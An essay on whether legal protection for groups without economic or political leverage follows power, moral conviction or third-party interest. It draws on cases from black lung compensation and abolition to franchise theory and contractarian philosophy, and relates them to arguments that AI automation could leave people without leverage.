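# Moral progress for groups without economic or political leverage

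## What leverage is, and how to tell it from moral commitment

Since the late eighteenth century, states have extended legal protection to enslaved people, children, disabled people and animals, although these groups could do little to reward or punish those who ruled them. Some scholars explain this by power that the groups had after all, others by the moral conviction of outsiders, and others by what third parties stood to gain. Each explanation has different implications for a group that loses whatever power it had.

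Two laws illustrate the difference between leverage and moral commitment. In February 1969, coal miners in West Virginia walked out to demand compensation for black lung, the disease that coal dust causes. When a committee of the state legislature produced only a weak bill, all of the state's miners, more than 40,000 people, stopped work, and the legislature passed a stronger one, according to *Black Lung Movement*, an entry in the state's online encyclopedia, e-WV. The miners went back the morning after the governor signed it, according to the history site Clio. In 1999, the European Union's *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* prohibited keeping laying hens in cages without a nest, litter or perch from 2012. From 2003 until the ban, such a cage had to give each bird 550 square centimetres, a little less than a sheet of A4 paper. The miners could refuse to work until the law changed, but hens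 cannot withhold their eggs to demand better conditions.

### Three sources of protection

Leverage is a group's ability to make others worse off, either by withholding something they need (labour, taxes, votes, soldiers) or by imposing costs on them, as a revolt does. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven, in the American Sociological Review (2008), called the power to withhold "interdependent power". She noted that most theorists trace power to resources such as money, rank and weapons, which are concentrated at the top of society, so they cannot explain why people with none of these sometimes win. She argued that such people have power because others depend on what they do. They "mine the coal or tend the babies", and they can stop doing so. When Peruvian copper miners struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York rose to its highest level in eleven months.

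In Piven's account, this power usually goes unused. To use it, people have to notice that they have it, organise, break rules that exist partly to suppress it, and endure the stoppage themselves. So being useful is not enough to give a group leverage. An egg farm depends completely on its hens, but the hens have no leverage because they can't make their laying conditional on how the farmer treats them.

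Moral commitment is the willingness to make a sacrifice for a group's sake, or because a principle demands it, without expecting anything from the group in return. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999), gives the example of 769 cutlers in Sheffield who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. The definition requires a sacrifice because people can disapprove of something without giving anything up. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the British abolitionists, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown dwells on the many people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade and then did nothing. He compares them with people today who know that killing animals for food is cruel and eat meat anyway. So people may express wide sympathy for a group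 in a survey without being morally committed to it.

Third-party interest is a gain that people outside the group get from its protection, such as votes, status, less competition or insurance for themselves. The legal scholar Derrick Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, used it to explain the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision to end state-mandated segregation in public schools. He argued that white policymakers had come to see segregation as a liability because it damaged American credibility in the contest with Communist countries for the emerging third world and held back industry in the South.

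Most cases mix the three. Bell tentatively included among white interests a fear that Black Americans would not fight for a country that oppressed them, which is leverage. He also accepted that the principle of equality was motive enough for some whites. The West Virginia miners had help from physicians who held meetings across the coalfields, and an explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington in November 1968 had put their working conditions on national television. The directive on hens cites both a scientific finding that battery cages could not meet the birds' needs and a worry that unequal national rules would distort competition in the market for animal products.

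### A simple accounting rule

One inequality can hold the three explanations together. A society adopts a protection, and keeps it, when

moral concern + the group's leverage + third-party gains > the cost of protecting.

This is a severe simplification, but it shows what has to be true for a protection to survive a loss of power. For example, an imaginary country might pay a pension to the sick workers of one industry, at a cost of 100 million a year. Sympathetic outsiders would give up 30 million for the workers' sake. The workers can credibly threaten strikes that would cost 60 million. Shopkeepers and relatives, who would otherwise have to extend credit to the sick, gain 25 million. The total is 115 million, which is more than the pension costs, so the government keeps it. If the industry then automates and the workers lose the leverage of a strike threat, the total falls to 55 million,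 and the government drops the pension or cuts it until it costs less than that. To save the whole pension, moral concern would have to rise from 30 million to more than 75 million.

A neighbouring country is the same except that moral concern was worth 80 from the start. There the total falls from 165 to 105 and the pension survives. Before automation, nobody could have told the two countries apart by their laws, since both paid the pension in full. While a group has leverage, the laws don't show how strong the other terms are, which is why the history of groups with almost no leverage is informative.

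*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could leave whole populations without leverage, because states have served their citizens partly because they needed their labour, taxes and soldiers. People who were no longer needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers would have to rely on the moral concern of others and on any third parties who benefited from their welfare.

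The rule's terms have no common unit outside an invented example, and they affect one another: a strike can draw public sympathy, and a group that leaves the workforce may become less visible to the public. Repeal takes effort, so a protection can last after the sum that produced it has fallen. Adding the terms may also be a mistake. Under the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which he and Adam Smith discuss in the Cato Institute's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Recent Experience*, a regulation emerges and endures only with support from both moral campaigners and people who profit from it. If that is right, a protection with no third-party gains fails however strong the moral concern. Bell came close to this position when he wrote that Black Americans' interest in equality would prevail only where it converged with white interests. But his reason was that too few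 whites would act on morality alone, which is equally consistent with simple addition in which the moral term was positive but too small.

### Four tests

The three explanations make different predictions about evidence in the historical record, although nobody can read the terms of the rule directly from that record.

| Evidence | Leverage | Moral commitment | Third-party interest |
|---|---|---|---|
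| Who paid, and how much | People whom the group could hurt | The supporters themselves, knowingly | Others; the supporters came out ahead |
| Who campaigned and voted | The group, and politicians exposed to it | Outsiders, often against their own economic interest | Firms, parties or classes that stood to gain |
| What the timing follows | Strikes, wars, revolts, new voting rights | Changes in opinion and in moral organisation | Changes in profits and rivalries |
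| What happened when costs rose or campaigners left | Protection shrank as the group's power did | Protection held while conviction lasted | Protection lapsed once the gain was gone |

Kaufmann and Pape call a policy costly moral action only if it leaves the country's citizens materially worse off on balance, many of those citizens recognise the cost, and the strongest supporters bear some of it. A small group that shifts the entire cost to others has merely hijacked the state. The size of the cost also matters, because even a very weak motive could produce a protection that costs almost nothing, which makes such a protection poor evidence for any of the explanations. Development aid without commercial strings averaged 0.23 percent of rich countries' national product between 1975 and 1996, while Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost roughly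 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

Votes can help distinguish conviction from interest when legislators had to choose between them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on an economics blog, describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on whether to end Britain's expensive naval patrols against slavers. They found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the trade, was the dominant factor behind support for the patrols. But a member of parliament may share a conviction or may only fear voters who hold it. In the second case, the member acts from interest, but the voters' conviction drives the vote, and an analyst who considers only the member's motives will miss it.

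Timing is most useful for telling leverage from moral commitment when only one thing changed. The miners' case comes close to this. Three US Public Health Service studies between 1924 and 1945 had not led to recognition of black lung, Britain had made the disease grounds for compensation in 1943, and delegates at the miners' own union conventions had been asking for a campaign since 1942. Then 282 men at one mine struck on 18 February 1969, and the governor signed a law on 11 March. Knowledge of the disease had not changed much in those three weeks, which suggests that the strike made the difference. Bell reasoned in the same way about school segregation. Black plaintiffs had attacked it for a hundred years, so he argued that something other than the justice of their claim must explain why the Court ruled against it in 1954. His inference is weaker than the one about the miners because white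 moral opinion may also have shifted in the years after the Second World War, and timing alone cannot show whether that shift or something else moved the Court.

Durability is perhaps the most informative test, though it takes the longest to apply. Piven observes that once protests subside, opponents cut back even the limited gains. Black lung benefits partly fit this pattern. Congress loosened the eligibility rules in 1972, the cost approached a billion dollars a year, and in 1982 the Reagan administration stopped presuming that any miner with fifteen years' experience qualified. But the programme survived, and in 2022, more than half a century after the strike, Congress made permanent the tax on coal that pays for it. Leverage alone does not easily explain this, although taxpayers had their own reason to want the coal industry to pay.

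### Why stated motives settle little

All four tests look at conduct because the reasons people give for passing a law can mislead in both directions. Moral language can hide self-interest. French and American observers suspected that Britain's anti-slavery patrols were a device for controlling the seas. People with moral convictions can also argue from self-interest. According to Kaufmann and Pape, abolitionist leaders usually played down the cost of each step, and some advocates of suppression promised new trade with Africa that never came. Campaigners have good reason to talk this way when they need the votes of unconvinced people. A law's legal basis can also affect the reasons it states. The Council based the hens' directive on its powers over the common agricultural market, which may be one reason why a law about the welfare of birds mentions competition. Bell thought that the judges'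 real reasons in racial cases might be unspoken and even subconscious, in which case even honest testimony would not reveal them.

A motive also doesn't have to be selfless to be moral. Brown thinks that probably every opponent of slavery at the time, except the Quaker Anthony Benezet, had some other purpose that mattered to him as much as the abolitionist cause. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, joined at 23 or 24 and hoped to make his name by it, but Brown does not think this made him insincere. Many of the religious Dissenters who formed the core of the movement believed that God would punish England for its sins, so they were protecting themselves as well as the enslaved. Concern for national reputation can work similarly. *Do ourselves credit and render a lasting service to mankind* argues that Britain intervened against the Barbary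 pirates, who traded in enslaved Europeans, partly to show that it applied its professed principles consistently.

Fear of God, guilt and national honour therefore count as moral motives, because they are non-material. The legal scholar Huq has asked what Bell counted as an "interest". The question is fair, since a theory that treats every satisfaction as an interest can explain any event. A workable way to separate interests from moral motives is to ask whether someone indifferent to the cause could enjoy the gain. A sugar producer profits from a ban on his rival's methods whatever he thinks of them. But people feel guilty about the slave trade only if they believe it is wrong, and a country's honour suffers only where people think the practice is shameful.

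Moral commitment to a group, in this sense, need not include much respect for it. Brown says that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected them to go on working after slavery ended. A group that depends on other people's conviction lacks the leverage to bargain over the terms of its protection, so it gets the terms those people think are right.

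### What counts as progress, and which cases reach the record

Progress here means enforced protection, which is a legal rule or public provision that shields a group's interests and that somebody makes effective. A statute that nobody enforces does not count. The federal law that followed the miners' strike meets this standard because it required four inspections a year of every underground coal mine, according to *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*, a page from the US mine safety agency (MSHA). The hens' directive was for years a more doubtful case. It obliged member states to carry out inspections, but in 2008 the European Commission found that producers in most of them had made very little progress in replacing the old cages, according to a summary of the Commission's communication in the legislative database Parltrack.

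In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for improvements that come about through people's moral capacities or that improve those capacities. They also allow a weaker sense, which covers improvements made from any motive. Their example is the emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which extended Roman citizenship to the free men of the empire, possibly to raise taxes or find recruits. The weaker sense suits a comparison of explanations, because a definition that required moral motives would rule out other explanations from the start. Buchanan and Powell also stress that judgements of progress are local, because conditions can improve for one group while they worsen for another, even in the same society.

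Selection bias is a harder problem. Societies remember the protections they granted and celebrate the people who fought for them. A group that never gained protection left no statute or roll call, and often no petition, so historians have less to find. Kaufmann and Pape acknowledge this in their own work. They chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they count it as the only clear case of its kind. States almost never make such efforts, and Kaufmann and Pape note that nobody did anything to save Cambodia.

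The bias also affects the other explanations, since defeated strikes and failed revolts are less famous than successful ones. But it most affects claims about groups with no leverage, because their failures attract the least attention. One well-documented case in which people gave such a group lasting protection without gaining anything from it would refute the claim that leverage is necessary. It would not show how often moral commitment is enough, because no one has counted the groups for which it was not.

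## The view that protection follows power

### Why states might look after people they need

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep large institutions working in their interest. People act deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a firm or choose what to buy. They also have influence without having to intend it, because economies and states cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and payments for labour about 60 percent, so firms mostly have to make what people want and pay people to make it. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to staff security forces with people who might refuse an order.

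Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second, unintended influence matters more than elections. They think people underrate it because "we have never seen its absence". They also argue that deliberate influence depends on it. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers with machines, and a government that gains little from its citizens' work can restrict their liberties without losing much.

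David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, put the historical claim more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He said that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us", and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". In his account, democracy spread through competition between states and owed little to moral enlightenment. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power, he argued, had better armies and more productive economies.

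Duvenaud was less certain about what would follow if states stopped needing people. He granted that people might go on receiving a small share of a machine economy indefinitely, since keeping them alive would be very cheap. This concession is important because protecting people so cheaply would require little moral concern. But he worried that the cost would rise later, once people and machines had to compete for land or energy.

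Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view of democracy in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work, in most cases oil. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, used them as a preview of an automated economy. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, which economists call the "resource curse". By analogy, an "intelligence curse" would set in when governments and firms earned their money from AI and no longer had a financial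 reason to invest in people.

In the original essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago argued that states and large companies look after people because people bring them taxes or profits and can help remove them from power, not "out of the goodness of their heart". Silicon Valley companies did their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. A government that relies on taxes builds schools because educated workers earn more, while one that relies on oil needs only enough skilled people to get the oil to the port. Citizens without an income of their own also find it harder to make demands. In a fully automated economy, Drago and Laine expect ordinary people to depend, at best, on the charity of the powerful.

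They think the incentives would be worse than those in oil states. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run the bureaucracy and serve in the army. In a reply to readers in the discussion *I've held this view for years*, Drago limited the comparison to the incentives that AI and oil create.

Oil states vary a great deal, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both received slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people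 remained in abject poverty. Since neither ruler depended much on taxing his subjects, the need for taxes cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, and spend on welfare according to the threats they perceive. If they are right, leverage still explains Oman's hospitals, but the leverage came from possible rebels rather than taxpayers.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than 300,000 dollars per inhabitant, and its people are among the richest in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to good government, which Norway had before it found oil. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with strong democracies did not. This gives some hope that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But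 Norway gets only about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norwegian governments have therefore always needed Norwegians to work, and no oil state has yet shown how a government behaves when it needs almost none of its people.

### How a threat can produce the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) gave the leverage view its most precise form. They asked why the rulers of nineteenth-century Europe gave poor people the vote when poor voters could be expected to tax the rich. They argued that the rich feared revolution and that the poor would not have trusted any smaller concession.

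An invented country of 100 people illustrates the model. Twenty are rich and earn 60 a year each, and 80 are poor and earn 10 each. The government can tax all incomes at a single rate and hand the money back in equal grants. The rate cannot go above 40 percent, because people would then switch to untaxed production at home, which yields 60 percent as much. At 40 percent, a poor person pays 4 in tax, receives a grant of 8 and ends up with 14. A rich person pays 24, receives 8 and ends up with 44.

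The rich govern at first. In most years a revolt would gain the poor nothing, but in one year out of twenty, on average, a war or a slump gives them an opening. If they take it, they destroy half of the country's income for good and divide the rest among themselves, which gives each of them 12.5 a year. The rich are left with nothing. When an opening comes, the rich can respond in three ways:

1. They can do nothing. The poor then compare 10 a year with 12.5 and revolt.
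2. They can keep power and pay the highest possible grants. The poor get 14 this year, but they know that the danger will probably have passed by next year and that the payments will then stop. If they value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, payments that come only in dangerous years are worth the same to them as a steady income of about 10.6. They revolt.
3. They can give the poor the vote. The poor are the majority, so they set the tax at 40 percent every year and receive 14 for good. This is better than revolting, and the rich keep 44 instead of losing everything.

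The rich would prefer to pay only when they are in danger, but they cannot bind themselves to keep a promise after the danger has passed. They therefore extend the franchise, which transfers the decision about payment to the poor.

A more frequent threat of revolt can lead to less democracy. If the poor could revolt in four years out of five, they would expect the grants to continue most of the time, so a tax of about 30 percent in the dangerous years would be enough to prevent a revolt. The rich would then stay in power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while its old elite kept control, whereas Britain and France extended the franchise.

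If the opening never comes, the rich have no reason to pay or to share power. They set the tax at zero, so each poor person earns 10 a year indefinitely and gets no transfer, even though the country is as rich as before and the poor are as numerous and as badly off. Kulveit and colleagues fear something like this when they argue that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it could pressure the government.

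### What the model leaves open

Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the rich can never take back the vote once they have extended it. The poor in the example would go on receiving 14 a year even if the threat of revolt disappeared the day after they got the vote. So the model doesn't imply that democracies would stop protecting people who lost their leverage, unless one also assumes that keeping the vote depends on a continuing ability to resist. They defend their assumption on the grounds that excluding people is difficult once they can vote and have formed parties, and they leave coups to other work. They also report that France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850.

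The model also assumes that everybody cares only about their own income. It can therefore show that selfish rulers could have extended the franchise, but not that the actual rulers were selfish. Suppose the rich in the example were kind enough to accept a tax of 10 percent even in quiet years, which would give each poor person 11. A revolt would still offer the poor more than temporary grants would, so the rich would still have to give them the vote. A historian would see unrest, then reform, then a tax of 40 percent, exactly as with a selfish elite. The only difference would be in the quiet years before the reform, when each poor person would have 11 a year instead of 10, and that difference would be permanent if no threat ever came.

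Acemoglu and Robinson rely on the historical record to argue that fear mattered more than conviction. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the British electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden completed its democratisation in 1918, amid an economic crisis, mass protests and news of revolution abroad. When the prime minister Earl Grey introduced his reform bill in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Grey's words are weak evidence of his motives, though, since he had to win over legislators who feared reform.

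Acemoglu and Robinson's main argument against a moral explanation is about timing. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since early in the century, yet German and Swedish elites gave way long after British and French ones. They conclude that unrest and inequality fit the dates better than ideas do. But a book can be available long before the people in power believe it or reformers organise around it. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against the theory that Enlightenment ideas were sufficient than against the theory that moral opinion changed at different speeds in different countries.

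Some broader statistical evidence supports the role of fear. According to *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), Aidt and Jensen (2014) found that extensions of the franchise across Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed indicators of revolutionary threat. Such indicators are important because a threat that wins concessions leaves no revolution for historians to observe. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage* (2004), Lizzeri and Persico noted that peaceful extensions are hard to explain in standard models because they dilute the elite's power. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that these extensions were peaceful because the elite conceded in time. That reply is reasonable where there is separate evidence of fear, but without such evidence almost any peaceful reform could count as a response to a threat.

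Acemoglu and Robinson themselves make an exception for women. They think British women won the vote mostly because social attitudes changed, since the suffragettes bombed railway stations but never seriously threatened a revolution. They add that giving women the vote did little to redistribute money from rich to poor. In their account, then, values could decide who got the vote when the elite had little to lose.

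### Baker's study of excluded groups

The working men who gained the vote had a good deal of leverage. In *What helped the voiceless?*, Mauricio Baker (2020) asked what past reforms imply for groups with less, such as animals and future generations. Baker concentrated on the end of the slave trade and slavery and on the extension of voting rights to poorer people, and looked more briefly at child protection, environmental conservation, climate policy and the early regulation of genetic engineering. Inspired by Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, Baker developed a verbal model in which one group decides whether to include another, mostly by weighing what it would materially gain or lose. The short version of the study lists seven factors.

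| Factor | Favours | One of Baker's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from exploiting the group | Exclusion | Slavery ended relatively early in New England, where it was less profitable |
| Cost of including the group | Exclusion | More unequal states in the Americas democratised later and often reverted |
| Hostile values | Exclusion | Racism helped to sustain slavery |
| The group's ability to resist | Inclusion | Enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery by revolt |
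| Its usefulness as an ally | Inclusion | France, the United States and Cuba freed slaves partly to gain their military support |
| Inclusive values | Inclusion | Abolitionist associations campaigned in Britain, New England and Puerto Rico |
| Pressure from other societies | Inclusion | Britain promoted antislavery abroad |

A group without any power cannot resist and has nothing to offer an ally. Inclusive values and foreign pressure can still help it, but others have as much reason to exploit it as they would if it were strong. Baker concluded that the prospects of "totally powerless groups are not very bright", and warned against assuming that moral concern will keep expanding because it has expanded before. In the same study, written in 2020, Baker made an early version of the argument about AI, which is that automating human labour on a massive scale would by default push strongly towards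 eroding democracy.

Baker suggested that laws often change first, under pressure, and values follow, the reverse of what people usually suppose. Once the law has changed, the newly included group can spread favourable ideas about itself, businesses that profited from its exclusion disappear, and other people get used to the new rule. In that case, today's nearly universal disapproval of slavery would be partly a result of emancipation, and would be weak evidence of how many people disapproved when slavery was profitable. Baker called this part of the theory speculative.

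Baker argued that industrialisation could explain why so many of these reforms came within the last few centuries, in reply to the objection that the timing shows moral ideas must have played a part. Cities and better communications made it easier for excluded people to organise, and rioters could do more damage to a factory owner's machines than to a landowner's fields. Elites therefore had more to lose from repression. This explanation fits workers much better than children or animals, because industrialisation did not help those groups organise.

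Baker was open about the study's limits. Baker was not a professional historian, and the study came out of a summer's research in a university programme. Baker built the model from the same cases used to support it, so its good fit is unsurprising. Baker thought the model was too simple to be merely overfitted, but a real test would need cases that were not used to build it.

Some of the causal claims are also open to dispute. Baker counted slave resistance as a significant motive for Britain's abolition of the slave trade, which came two or three years after the rebels in Haiti forced Napoleon's troops to withdraw. Animal Charity Evaluators, an organisation that studies how to help animals, reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings did not play a major role in the 1807 abolition. Opponents of abolition invoked that threat far more often than supporters did.

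The choice of cases may be a bigger problem than any of these. Enslaved people and disenfranchised workers did valuable work and could revolt, so a study that concentrates on them will find that leverage mattered, but it can't show what would have happened to these groups without leverage. Baker's findings on groups that never had leverage are more mixed. Baker argued that conservation and the regulation of genetic engineering mainly served people who already had power. But laws against cruelty to children, other than child labour laws, passed soon after organisations began to campaign for them. Their early advocates seem to have had humanitarian motives, and the laws required little sacrifice.

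### What the view has to explain away

Leverage could have been the main cause of most large gains without being necessary for every gain. The evidence from voting rights in Europe and from slave revolts supports the weaker claim that power usually helps and often decides the outcome. The most pessimistic predictions about automation depend on the stronger claim that protection does not survive without power. A defender of that claim has to account for every case in which people knowingly made large sacrifices to protect a group that could not have hurt them.

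In some cases the group may have had leverage that is easy to overlook. Disabled people, for example, have relatives who vote, and a disabled veteran may have comrades who still carry weapons. A defender of the view can also look for someone else who gained from the reform, or argue, as Acemoglu and Robinson do about women's suffrage, that the powerful lost too little for the reform to need much explanation. These replies are fair if evidence supports them, but they become too easy to make if any riot counts as a threat and any gain to anyone counts as the real motive.

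Britain's long campaign against the Atlantic slave trade was expensive, by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate. The Africans whom naval patrols took off slave ships could not vote in Britain, paid no British taxes and could not threaten Britain if the patrols stopped. A defender of the leverage view would have to show either that Parliament was responding to enslaved people elsewhere who could revolt, or that Britain expected to profit from the campaign in some other way.

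## The view that moral conviction can protect people who have no power

It is easier to explain why an employer makes concessions to strikers than why voters would pay to protect strangers who can neither repay nor punish them. Anyone who attributes such protection to moral conviction has to explain where the conviction comes from and why it extends beyond family, friends and useful allies.

### How concern might spread

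The philosopher Peter Singer gave one explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that altruism began as a biological tendency to help relatives and people who return favours, but argued that people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another. Appealing to their own interests does not persuade others, so they have to give reasons that a neutral listener could accept, and such reasons tend to apply to more cases than they had in mind.

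A farmer whose neighbour has dammed their stream might argue that his own children's thirst matters as much as that of the neighbour's children. The argument works, but it also applies to the children in the next village downstream, whose water the farmer takes. To dismiss them, he would have to explain why their thirst counts for less, and a neutral listener will not accept where they live as a reason. If thirst is what matters, the argument covers cattle too. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on may end up further along than they meant to go.

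This process doesn't require the village downstream to have any power, but it does require the farmer to care about consistency. People can tolerate an inconsistency for a long time when correcting it would be expensive, as the scale of factory farming suggests. They may also correct it only partly. Buchanan and Powell point out that many abolitionists thought Africans rational enough to have a natural right to freedom and to the fruits of their labour, but did not think them equal to whites. Abraham Lincoln and Charles Darwin both took this view. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that powerful people correct such biases on their own, and argues that the oppressed have to contest their treatment themselves.

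Buchanan and Powell's own theory is that inclusive morality depends on circumstances. They argue that human moral psychology is flexible, and reject the idea that evolution "hard-wired" people to exclude outsiders. In their account, strangers could expose early humans to disease, violence or competition for food, so signs of these dangers still make people suspicious and loyal to a narrow group. People who are safe and prosperous are freer to care about outsiders, but their concern shrinks when they feel threatened, even if a politician invented the threat.

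If Singer is right, protection should follow public argument and spread from one group to others that resemble it in the relevant respect. Reversals should be uncommon, because hard times do not make a bad excuse valid. If Buchanan and Powell are right, protection should spread in secure and prosperous periods and recede during wars, epidemics and economic slumps, even without new arguments against the group.

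In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, the rich share power because they fear the poor, whereas in Buchanan and Powell's theory fear makes people less willing to include others. Both effects could operate at once, since an elite may concede the vote to people it likes less than before. But a group too weak to frighten anyone cannot win concessions through fear, and it can still suffer when fear of something else makes the public less generous.

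Prosperity is hard to use as evidence for either side because industrialisation made societies richer and safer while also, in Baker's account, giving workers more leverage. The protection of children and animals is a better test.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone owes protection to the powerless. In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make people feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that people would not, properly speaking, be under any restraint of justice towards them. The creatures could own nothing and would have to give up whatever their masters wanted.

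This conclusion follows from Hume's theory of what justice is for. By justice he meant mainly the rules about property and promises, and he argued that they exist only because they are useful. Nobody claims the air as property, because there is enough for everyone. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever they need to survive, because respecting property would no longer serve any purpose. In ordinary life, goods are scarce and people are only moderately generous, so everyone gains if they all respect each other's property. The masters of Hume's creatures would gain nothing by respecting the creatures' property, because the creatures could not harm them.

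*Hume on Resentment* stresses how much these creatures have in common with people. They can obey, give up possessions and resent their inferior status. They lack only the strength to make others take their resentment into account.

Hume believed that this was plainly the situation of animals, but he also applied the idea to human beings. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in the masters' position, and that they threw off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity". So in Hume's own example, the people without power received neither justice nor gentle usage. He noted that women had been reduced to something like slavery in many nations, but could commonly win a share of men's rights through charm and persuasion.

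Hume also described an expanding circle, in which rules of justice begin within a family, extend to a society when families unite, and extend further when societies trade with one another. He called this a "natural progress of human sentiments", but in his account it continues only as long as people discover further advantages in dealing with one another. Singer's farmer, by contrast, has to consider the village downstream even if it has nothing to sell him.

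### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier, the most influential modern philosopher in this tradition, tried to show that self-interested people have reason to accept moral rules. His theory is a form of contractarianism, which derives moral rules from an agreement that rational people would make for their own benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier proposed in 2013 that the parties should compare what fraction of their possible gain from cooperation each would receive, and choose the arrangement that makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

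Suppose Ann can produce 20 sacks of grain a year on her own and Ben can produce 10, but together they can produce 60. Cooperation adds 30 sacks. Either could gain at most 30, so the fairest division on Gauthier's principle gives each half. Ann ends up with 35 sacks and Ben with 25.

A third person, Carl, produces 2 sacks alone and cannot increase what the others produce. If Ann and Ben admit him on equal terms, the three divide the same 30 extra sacks and each gains 10. Carl then has 12, but Ann falls from 35 to 30 and Ben from 25 to 20, so they have no self-interested reason to let him in. The principle for dividing the gains is fair to Carl, but it applies only to people whom the others have a reason to admit.

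Gauthier tried to stop the strong from taking what they wanted before the bargain. Under his "Lockean proviso", people may not bring to the bargain any gains they made by leaving others worse off. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that differences in natural talent would remain even if the proviso removed the effects of all past domination. The proviso also prepares people for cooperation, so it does not help someone with whom nobody wants to cooperate. Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

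Eggers notes in *Applied ethics A challenge to contractarianism* that the agreement is purely hypothetical, so these people's inability to give express consent should not exclude them. Carl is excluded because the others gain nothing from making an agreement with him.

### What the critics say is owed

Allen Buchanan, who later wrote with Powell, called views like Gauthier's "justice as reciprocity". He contrasted them with a "subject-centered" view, in which people are owed justice because of what they are like, for example because they can feel, or because they can reason and plan their lives. Buchanan did not deny that reciprocity creates duties. Ann owes Ben a share of the grain because he helped to grow it. But Buchanan thought Carl could be wronged even if he was unable to help anyone. If Ann and Ben took his 2 sacks, they would treat him unjustly even though he could do nothing about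 it.

In Buchanan and Powell's view, the popularity of human rights shows that many people have abandoned the older idea that justice is owed only to those who can benefit or harm others, since people have human rights whether or not they can do either. They add that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on other people's choices. For example, dyslexia is not a disability in a society without writing, and short sight is a serious one in a society that depends on reading but has no glasses. This is a strong objection to making justice depend on contribution, because the people who design an economy could exclude others from justice by leaving them no way to contribute.

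Gauthier could reply that this begs the question. He wanted to give reasons to someone who asks why they should be moral at all, and the intrinsic worth of persons will not move someone who doesn't already care about it. The reply has some force, but it also shows the limits of Gauthier's project. Even if self-interest cannot justify protecting Carl, other reasons might, and most people have motives besides self-interest that they can act on.

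Martha Nussbaum extended the criticism to John Rawls, whose theory of justice is much less harsh than Gauthier's. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it. But he assumed that they could all cooperate fully over a complete life, and postponed the question of people who could not. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum argued that this approach failed to adequately protect disabled people, the inhabitants of the poorest countries, and animals. She traced the problem to treating the people who choose the principles as the same people the principles are for. Someone who cannot negotiate may still have interests that the principles should protect.

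Nussbaum proposed that every society must bring each person to a minimum level of ten central capabilities, including health, emotional attachment, play and control over one's surroundings. One of her examples is Sesha Kittay, who has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Kittay loves dancing to music in her wheelchair and returns her parents' hugs. Nussbaum did not expect Kittay to repay society economically for her support, but argued that she was entitled to it anyway. For animals, the standard is a dignified life suited to their species.

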